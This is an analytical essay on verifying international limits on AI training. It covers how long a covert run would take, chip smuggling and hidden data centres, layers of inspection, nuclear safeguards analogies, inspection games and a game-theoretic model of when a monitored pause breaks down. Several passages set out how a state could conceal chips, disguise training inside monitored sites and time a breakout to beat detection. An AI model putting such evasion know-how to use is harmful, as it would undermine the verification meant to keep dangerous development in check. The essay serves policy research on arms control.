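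Military power also depends on more than software. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Finding submarines and intercepting missiles would take sensors and interceptors, which a state would have to build somewhere. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that countries able to expand their industry faster could also gain power, perhaps decisively. New factories on that scale would be much harder to hide than a data centre.

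*Against racing to AGI* suggests that even if each generation of AI is better than the last, there may be no generation that gives its owner a decisive advantage over a state only one generation behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, but warns that a decisive lead could replace international anarchy with hierarchy.

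The evidence so far supports the sceptics when a violator has a good model but few chips. Their argument is weaker for cyber operations, which need no new factories. Chan and colleagues think that cyber defences could keep pace with attacks if both improve at the speed of AI, but states that obeyed the agreement might lack an equally good model to defend themselves. In claiming that an isolated model soon falls behind, the sceptics also assume that others are still advancing, which wouldn't be true under a flat cap.

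A violator with access to large data centres is more worrying. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought calculates that this could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to about two weeks, assuming, as the project does, that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster. If the violator could keep control of those data centres for even a few weeks, finishing the first model might well be enough.

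### When a violation is complete

A violation is complete once the violator would keep what it gained despite the response that other states are able and willing to make. When that point comes depends on those states as well as on the model, and it may be before or after training ends.

Suppose A's secret run takes six months. A then wants to use the model for another eight months on the same hidden chips to develop a successor good enough to change the military balance. If B finds and destroys the chips in month seven, A keeps the first model's weights but loses the means to develop the successor. The violation isn't complete until month fourteen, even though the first model is ready in month six.

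Now suppose that A only wants a model that can break into B's networks, and that the checkpoint from month four is already good enough. If A has copied it to a few small sites that B can't find or shut down, the violation is complete two months before training ends. A would still have the model if B destroyed the data centre in month five.

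## How long a secret run takes and how fast others can respond

A breakout succeeds if the violator secures its gain before the other parties can stop it. The time the violator needs, counted from the first step of the violation, is its completion time. The time the others need is their response time, which has four parts. The violator wins the race if

*completion time* < *time to detect* + *time to attribute* + *time to decide* + *time to act*

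In the example of A's secret run, counting from the start of training, A has a model that can break into B's networks in month four and would have the successor that changes the military balance in month fourteen. Suppose B takes five months to notice the run, one to establish that A's government is behind it, two to decide what to do and one to destroy the chips, for a total response time of nine months. B then stops the run five months before the successor is ready, but five months after A has the model that can break into B's networks.

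Detection ends when someone has evidence that something is wrong, though that evidence may fall well short of proof. Attribution means working out what the hardware is doing and who is responsible. A hall full of chips might be running a weather model, and a company might be training an AI system without its government's knowledge. Moscow's denials during the seizure of Crimea helped prolong attribution.

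How long B takes to decide depends mostly on politics. B's leaders may want to consult allies and will weigh the risk of war. If they never decide, even a slow violation succeeds. Acting can take minutes if inspectors can cut the power to a site, or months if B has to organise sanctions or plan a strike.

The stages can overlap. B might prepare a strike while its analysts are still arguing about satellite photographs. Governments could also agree beforehand which breaches would trigger a response and what that response would be. A has to guess B's response time before starting, and may guess badly, as Argentina did over the Falklands.

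### The arithmetic of a training run

The training itself is the easiest part of the completion time to calculate:

*time* = *total FLOP* ÷ (*number of chips* × *speed per chip* × *utilisation*)

An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of it that they achieve. At 40%, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips takes 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds, or 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days. The same sum gives these times for other cases:

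| H100s | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 500,000 | 80 minutes | 29 days |

A cheat using the 16 chips that MIRI's draft allows at an unmonitored site would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The earlier estimate of two years assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the limit and roughly as large as the biggest runs of 2025.

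These times are for a single run that goes well. A real project also spends computing power on experiments and failed attempts, and utilisation tends to fall as more chips work together. Better methods, however, can shorten a run. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, in two years 100,000 chips could match today's 145-day run in about 16 days.

### Gathering the chips

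A government with 500,000 chips could finish a very large run in a month, which is less time than many governments take to agree on sanctions. Collecting the chips would take much longer. Suppose A can divert 10,000 a month from legitimate uses. It reaches 100,000 after ten months and then trains for about five. If it waits until it has 500,000, it trains for only one month, but gathering the chips takes more than four years. In both cases, B's best chance of noticing comes before the prohibited run starts.

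Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the H100's performance at about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar, or roughly $45,000 a chip. Half a million chips would cost about $23 billion. The Apollo programme at its peak took a share of American GDP that would be worth about $244 billion a year today, so a great power could afford the chips. It would also need a building for them and about 700 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of a large power-station unit.

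Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can be diverted despite controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 in breach of American export controls, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, although smuggled chips go to many different buyers.

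The smuggling estimate is an imperfect guide to cheating on an agreement. The smugglers only had to get past American customs rules, whereas a party to an agreement would also have to deceive foreign inspectors on its own territory. But if outsiders can't tell whether the number smuggled was 10,000 or several hundred thousand, they would struggle to certify that a rival had declared everything.

The industry's growth makes the count even harder. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. An inventory accurate to within 1% could miss 100,000 H100-equivalents in the 2025 stock and a million in the projected 2027 stock.

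### What inspectors could see

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice. Such a site could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months, so B can't rely on spotting the building.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose relying on several methods at once. Their working paper for RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification:

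| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own work for confidential checks | Unsolved technical problems; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the traffic between chips with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
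| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a violation confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, but several together would be more reliable. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a project within a year, the chance that at least one would expose it is about 88%. Real layers are probably less independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can also coach them for their interviews.

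Taps and sensors help only where inspectors know about the chips. They could show, perhaps quickly, that a declared data centre was doing undeclared work. To find a hidden data centre, states would depend more on people and intelligence agencies, with help from satellite images, financial audits and records of who has held each chip. Chips that refuse to do prohibited work would also help, but nobody has yet made them secure enough. According to Baker and colleagues, violators could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done, while the checks that rely on people need little preparation. Relying on people makes detection time very hard to predict, because an engineer might report the work in the first week or never.

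Baker and colleagues set out to design monitoring for the use of thousands of chips over several months. That covers any serious attempt to train a frontier model today, but 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit in three days. An agreement with a limit that low would need closer monitoring.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better sensors should shorten detection time, but they may also make states less willing to accept inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might use their visits to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

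Daley thinks the same conflict would be worse with AI. To confirm that a training run is below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The answers would also show how fast the state could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A state that fears this will offer less data. Its rival will then be less sure of compliance, and the rival's domestic opponents of the agreement will have a reason to demand more access. AI tools that extract more from the same data improve detection, but they also let a monitor learn more by accident.

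He proposes monitoring that uses technical means to separate proof of compliance from all other information, so that the inspected state can check what information has left the site. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. No AI inspections exist to study, so he argues from the history of nuclear and biological arms control. His argument applies mainly to declared sites, and B's intelligence agencies can look for hidden ones without A's permission.

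Daley's example is also an easier case than a cap, because the agreement he imagines lets states train models of any size if they declare and monitor the large runs. A state that has given up large runs under a cap has more to lose from a rival's cheating, so it would probably want even more access.

He also writes that learning of a prohibited run after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that begin with tighter inspections. Evidence from the chips would speed up detection, and the challenge procedure would speed up attribution. Starting with inspections might also speed up the decision to respond, because a government can order them much more readily than an air strike.

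### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing power China could secretly obtain under Plan A, the group's proposal for a monitored slowdown. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, also competently, begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One reader of the supplement puts its middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance of detection.

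In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research and development. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that so few chips would go missing because investigators could trace most chips outside the large data centres through the records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. He reports that they could locate 98.5% of all existing chips. With the remaining 1.5%, an intelligence explosion would take more than a decade.

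The AI Futures Project's figure of a decade is much longer than the 29 days in the training table, because the table covers a single huge run on 500,000 chips. The project counts the violation as complete only when the hidden team has built AI powerful enough to overturn the balance of power between states, which would take a long series of experiments and better models. A violator that wanted only one good hacking model would finish much sooner.

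*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further research, bases the slow progress on an estimate that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with ten times less computing power (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If that ratio holds over larger differences, a hidden team with a hundredth of a leading project's computing power would take 36 years to do what the leader does in one, with a range of 12 to 64 years. The plan also requires companies to publish their research, so the hidden team could copy other people's methods. This helps explain why the project's own estimate is nearer the low end of that range.

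The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10%. Secrecy is harder to keep the longer a project runs. If the risk of exposure were 15% a year, a team would have about a 20% chance of staying hidden for ten years, and a lower chance of succeeding, since the research could also fail.

The project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they think further work could improve the analysis considerably. Theft is one of the main uncertainties. A hidden team that stole a leading model's weights would skip years of work, so the plan depends on governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent such theft.

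Chips also wear out. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that, as they understood it, most fail after about five years. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace its hardware at least once while inspectors watched the factories.

Another commenter questions the emphasis on hardware. On one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as a single H100, so 1.5 million H100s would have the raw power of over a million brains. Estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude, but the argument depends only on today's methods being far less efficient than they could be. If a hidden team found a much better method, it might already have enough chips. The AI Futures Project replies that methods leak to covert projects while chips don't, so the plan slows research on methods and lets the number of chips grow. This doesn't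 address the commenter's other worry, that the team might work out a banned method on its own.

A different objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that China's real aim might be to slow America, so China would benefit even if its covert project failed. But China would get the slowdown by signing, whether or not it cheated. The objection supports cheating only if China expects the slowdown to continue after it gets caught.

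### The dry tinder objection

The estimate for covert projects is reassuring mainly because everyone else has so many more chips, but Forethought argues that those chips are also a danger. It compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire, so that the city would burn much faster if the fire got in.

Under Plan A, software progress pauses around 2030 while computing power keeps growing. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase by 2033 would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks, and a second hundredfold increase by 2040 would shorten it to perhaps a day. The AI Futures Project's interval is 3.5 to 8 times faster for each tenfold increase, so the 2033 figure could be anywhere from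 six days to a month.

Banned techniques would also accumulate, because companies would publish new training methods and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous. A state that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to try would rise during the 2030s, and each would have some reason to fear that another was about to move first.

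The estimate of a day is the weakest part of the argument. It extrapolates a rough rule across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, and some parts of research, such as testing a new model before relying on it, might not speed up that much. The intelligence explosion may not happen at all. But the objection still holds if the violator needs two weeks to finish, because B would have to detect the violation, attribute it, decide on a response and act within that time.

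Plan A tries to make a fast response possible by putting each side's chips where the other can disable them. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China's would be in Canada and would depend on American permission in the same way. If one side cheated, the other could withhold permission and destroy the buildings, so a response might take minutes.

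Forethought doubts that the other stages could be as quick. A violator might use AI to find holes in the monitoring system, and if detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its data centres.

Forethought worries most about the time it takes to decide how to respond. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, along with the chip factories and robots that by then make up most of the economy. It could keep them by joining the race instead. Destroying the data centres wouldn't even make the race fair, because the Americans would still have any copies of their AI they had sent elsewhere. A Chinese government that wasn't firmly convinced of the danger from AI itself might well hesitate,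 and a few days' delay could give the United States enough time to finish.

One fix Forethought suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would almost eliminate the time needed to decide, but the systems could destroy much of the world economy in response to a false alarm before anyone had checked it.

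Another option is to freeze the number of chips and let software advance slowly, which would make an open breakout slower. But software leaks more easily than hardware, so covert projects would benefit from the advances. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting chips might be easier to enforce and wants someone to work out that version in detail.

The critic who raised the problem of worn-out chips would go further and destroy the chip factories and many of the existing chips. He thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would then expose any covert project, and he expects a secretly built AI to do less harm in a world without huge data centres and robot factories for it to take over. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring a real advantage if nobody else had chips. Both points seem right, since a large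 stock of declared chips makes a hidden project less useful but also gives a state that breaks out openly far more chips to use.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has dealt with a similar timing problem for decades. It starts from the amount of material a state would need for a bomb, taken as about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components, assuming that the necessary workshops already exist. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* sets a goal for detecting a diversion of each:

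| Material | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to three weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

The IAEA's detection deadlines are shortest where a state has the least work left to build a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed similar reasoning when it tried to keep the country about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. But the IAEA's deadlines cover only detection. A state with separated plutonium could have the bomb components ready before the one-month deadline passes, and governments would still have to decide what to do. The deadlines therefore work partly by deterrence, since a state that expects to be found out within a month may not start.

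An AI inspectorate could work backwards in the same way. Suppose it monitors a site with 500,000 H100s, where a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days, and B needs three weeks to attribute, decide and act. Inspectors would have to detect the violation within eight days, so monthly visits would be too infrequent and monitoring would have to be nearly continuous. For a hidden site, inspectors would have to count the deadline from the theft of the chips.

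The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all, while the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, the same 500,000 chips could match the result of the 29-day run in about ten days a year later, and in about three days a year after that. A three-day run would finish long before a response that takes three weeks for attribution, decision and action, even if inspectors noticed the violation at once.

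## When rushing to finish pays

Even if a violator could probably finish before anyone stopped it, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain outweighs the penalties. A government that has already begun must also keep deciding whether to continue and how fast to work. Two short calculations with invented numbers illustrate these decisions, and a recent game-theoretic model also includes the other side's choices.

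### Continuing or stopping

Suppose A has begun a prohibited run and its leaders are having second thoughts. *G* is what they would gain by finishing, and *L* is the penalty that other states would impose afterwards. If B catches A before the run is finished, A gains nothing and pays a penalty *E*. With *p* as the chance that B catches A first, continuing is worth

(1 − *p*) × (*G* − *L*) − *p* × *E*

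Stopping is worth zero, provided that A can abandon the run without anyone finding out. Nobody has measured these quantities, so take *G* = 10, *L* = 4 and *E* = 3 purely for illustration:

| Chance that B catches A first | Value of continuing |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | −1.2 |
| 50% | +1.5 |
| 10% | +5.1 |

A does better to continue whenever the chance is below two in three. This is true even though the penalty is larger for a finished run than for an unfinished one, because only a finished run brings the gain.

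The chance that B catches A falls as A works, because less time remains in which B could notice. Suppose the chance was 80% for the whole run, with the risk spread evenly. Starting the run was then worth −1.2. Halfway through, the chance that B catches A in the remaining half is about 55%, and continuing is worth about +1.0. Continuing becomes worthwhile roughly a third of the way in. Threats that would have kept A from starting may therefore fail to make it stop.

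A government can be partway through a project that wasn't worth starting, perhaps because it underestimated the risk or began the run legally before the agreement came into force. An agreement that takes effect while large runs are under way would give their owners a strong reason to finish them quietly.

The formula leaves out two things that also favour continuing. A has already paid for its chips and won't get the money back by stopping. B might also discover the abandoned run later and punish A anyway. If A expects to lose 1 on average from that punishment, it will continue at any chance below 78%.

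But the risk may not be spread evenly. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme but can't see exactly how far along it is. Unless the two make a deal, the watching state lets the programme run until completion seems close, and then attacks. If B behaved like this, most of A's risk would come near the end of the run, so getting halfway would hardly improve A's position.

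Waiting is also risky for the watching state. In Bas and Coe's model, it sometimes misjudges the programme's progress, which can lead to a mistaken war or to the other state getting the bomb by surprise. They also find that better monitoring may encourage states to seek the bomb, perhaps because a watching state that expects to know when the programme is nearly finished has less reason to act early. With AI, B would have even less reason to wait, because a checkpoint from the middle of the training run may already be useful to A.

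### Rushing or going slowly

Suppose next that A's run takes 12 months, and that B discovers it at a rate of 0.05 a month, which means about a 5% chance each month. At a constant rate *h*, the chance of discovery within *t* months is

1 − e^(−*ht*)

where e is about 2.718. Over 12 months this comes to 45%. With four times as many chips A could finish in 3 months, but the bigger site would be easier to notice. The result depends on how much easier, as this table shows using the same invented gain and penalties:

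| Plan | Discovery rate per month | Chance of discovery | Value of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months, original chips | 0.05 | 45% | +1.9 |
| 3 months, four times the chips, twice as visible | 0.10 | 26% | +3.7 |
| 3 months, four times the chips, four times as visible | 0.20 | 45% | +1.9 |
| 3 months, four times the chips, eight times as visible | 0.40 | 70% | −0.3 |

Because nobody can take the finished model away, A has a reason to finish, but not necessarily to hurry. Hurrying lowers the risk only if visibility grows more slowly than the number of chips.

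That rule assumes B can stop the run as soon as B discovers it. If B needs three months to act, it can stop the 12-month run only if it discovers the run in the first nine months, which happens 36% of the time. It can't stop the three-month run, however visible the site is. So when B responds slowly, rushing gives a better chance of finishing, even if a large site is much easier to spot.

Rushing also means spending longer gathering chips. At the rate of 10,000 H100s a month assumed earlier, a state that gathers all its chips before starting a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would finish soonest with about 70,000, after roughly seven months of gathering and seven of training.

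A site with 70,000 H100s would draw around 100 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which maps data centres using satellite images, has said larger ones are more likely to be reported, while many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. These smaller sites can go unreported even though nobody is trying to hide them.

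There is only a rough upper estimate of how many AI chips are in deliberately hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which leaves around a million that might be in a secret cluster. Larger sites are clearly easier to detect, but nobody seems to know whether visibility rises faster or slower than the number of chips. It may rise in jumps, for example when a site outgrows the local power supply and needs a new power line.

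A could instead hide the run inside a data centre that inspectors already watch, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that the disguise requires much more computation, so hiding the run would slow it down. A government might accept the delay. Scher and Thiergart point out that research on preventing people from modifying published models mostly considers attackers with less than 1% of the original training computation. A state might use more than the entire original amount if it could do so in secret.

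### Inspections a cheat can't predict

B can also change the odds by how it inspects. Mathematicians call this problem an inspection game: the inspector has too few visits to cover every period, and the other side may want to cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the idea to Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn's Cold War work on arms reduction treaties. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the inspector ideally looks for a scheme that makes the other side choose to comply.

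In a simple example, an inspector can make one visit in two months, and a cheat needs one month without a visit. The cheat gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector comes while it is cheating. If the cheat could predict the month of the visit, it would cheat in the other month, so the inspector has to choose at random.

The inspector does best with a one-in-three chance of visiting in the first month and a two-in-three chance of visiting in the second. The second month gets more weight because, after an early visit, a cheat that has waited can break the rules without being caught. At these odds, the cheat expects to gain a third of a point whether it acts at once or waits to see when the inspector comes.

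*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models a cheat who can violate several times for different rewards. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the theft that completes a bomb is worth the most. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how much the cheat has already taken, which helps because the inspector usually doesn't know.

The result depends on an assumption in von Stengel's game that the penalty for each violation rises in proportion to its reward, which may not hold for AI. In the calculation for A's run, the penalty for getting caught stays at 3 however close A is to a gain of 10. With a fixed penalty, inspectors would probably need to come more often as the run neared completion.

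Von Stengel also shows that an inspector does better by announcing the odds of an inspection and committing to them. The other side then complies as long as any inspections remain, but is free to cheat after the last one. The quotas of three or seven inspections a year that the superpowers discussed in 1963 would have had this weakness. An AI agreement could avoid it by letting inspectors come at random, without a yearly quota.

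*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that random checks only need to catch a covert violator once, because the violator has to stay hidden every time. But faulty hardware or software might also cause a failed check, so a cheat can blame a malfunction. This problem doesn't arise in von Stengel's model, where an inspection during a violation always proves the violation.

### Gan's model of a pause

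The calculations so far take B's monitoring as given, but monitoring costs money and both sides have to agree to it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much they would be willing to pay for it. Much of the paper's starting scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI, but either might secretly continue.

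Gan's follower makes progress by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it slows down and would need 12 months of secret work to close a six-month gap.

A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a share *d* of whatever gap remains. The follower then catches up after

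ln(1 + *d* × *gap* ÷ *a*) ÷ *d* months

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *d* is 13% and copying starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, this gives about 12 months.

Neither country's AI advances during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can do its research faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, although the leader appears to be as far ahead as before. Gan takes the leader's response window to be this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

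Each country's choice depends on four payoffs. Gan sets the value of surviving at 1 and the value of strategic control at 4. Each country gets half the value of control unless one breaks out unopposed. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
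| --- | --- | --- |
| It advances and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

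Monitoring can change that. Suppose it would expose a secret project at a rate of *m* findings a month, and the window lasts *w* months. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its programme and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0, with no further penalty. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0

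Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 shows that the chance of escaping detection, e^(−*mw*), must be no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2. Taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*

With a 12-month window, B would need to average about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. Halving the window would double the required rate.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27 times *m*, while a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race. Neither will therefore accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, and the follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9 of the pause.

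| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. The AI Futures Project wants its pause to last five years, so in this example the agreement would lose support less than a third of the way through.

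The date when support for the pause ends depends heavily on the assumptions. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out the pause from the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, support would end in month 10.9. If the agreement also committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader, a joint pause would be less dangerous and support would last until month 25.5.

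Delays in restarting also bring the end forward, to month 14.8 for a one-month delay and month 10.9 for a two-month delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such a delay could arise when an agreement relies on chips that block forbidden work. A cheat might secretly prepare ways around the restrictions, while its rival would start unlocking its own chips only after discovering the breach. By the paper's reasoning, the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race.

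### When the rivals are nearly equal

Gan's follower is weak. Its own research moves only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and it keeps up mainly by copying. A stronger rival would catch up sooner:

| Position of the two countries | Window at the start (months) | When support for the pause ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months apart, follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
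| Six months apart, follower gets 41% from the leader | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, same computing power, no copying | 4.4 | Never begins |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never begins |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the window would only have to be 3.45 months long, and an agreement could begin.

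When rivals are exactly equal, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. If any lead were decisive, no realistic amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. Nobody knows, for the same reasons that researchers disagree about whether a finished model would be decisive at all. The table shows that the length required can determine whether an agreement is possible.

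The leader might cheat as well. In the main example, Gan gives the leader a fixed window of 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, support for the pause ends in month 12.4.

Support also depends on the expected outcome of a race. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from the pause and more reason to break out, and support ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9.

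### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that the values assigned to survival and control aren't based on evidence. The dates shouldn't be read as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The finding that a fixed lead gives less and less time is more robust, since it holds in the model whenever computing power grows and the follower can do some research of its own.

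It would not hold under an agreement that froze the number of chips. Better training methods could still shorten the window, but Gan doesn't model them separately.

Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds, because a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. A government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes would comply anyway, because the consequences of failure are bad enough. But a government that misjudged the odds, as Argentina's did over the Falklands, would have a good chance of succeeding. To cut the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for.

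Gan counts a breakout as successful when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI. Suppose instead that success means being first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause, while the leader complied, would go ahead for a time. But the leader would restart with far more computing power and still build such AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout would then matter only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to attack the leader's networks.

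The scheme depends on a threat to restart, which is believable only if the injured country would carry it out. In Gan's main example, racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it would restart. But the AI Futures Project thinks a race would be much more dangerous than this example assumes. In simulations based on its figures, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a full three-year pause does so 2.3% of the time. At those odds the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

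Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Support then ends in month 10.4 because the window is shrinking. In this version, the countries most afraid of a race would be least able to deter one at the beginning, when they would most want the agreement.

Even with adequate monitoring, both countries may still race in the model, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to cheat. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms and disputed evidence would probably make the agreement harder to sustain, while regular renewals could make it easier because cheating would put future cooperation at risk.

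### Why arms control is rare

Gan measures the burden of monitoring in resources, but historically states have worried much more about exposing their secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate the balance of power an arms race would produce, when doing so could in principle spare them the expense of the weapons. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

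*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) had already shown that the threat of a preventive war deters a state from investing in new weapons if a rival can see the investment. When the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to present the finished weapons as a fait accompli, and the rival may attack on mere suspicion. Coe and Vaynman ask why states keep such investments hidden when openness would avoid both outcomes.

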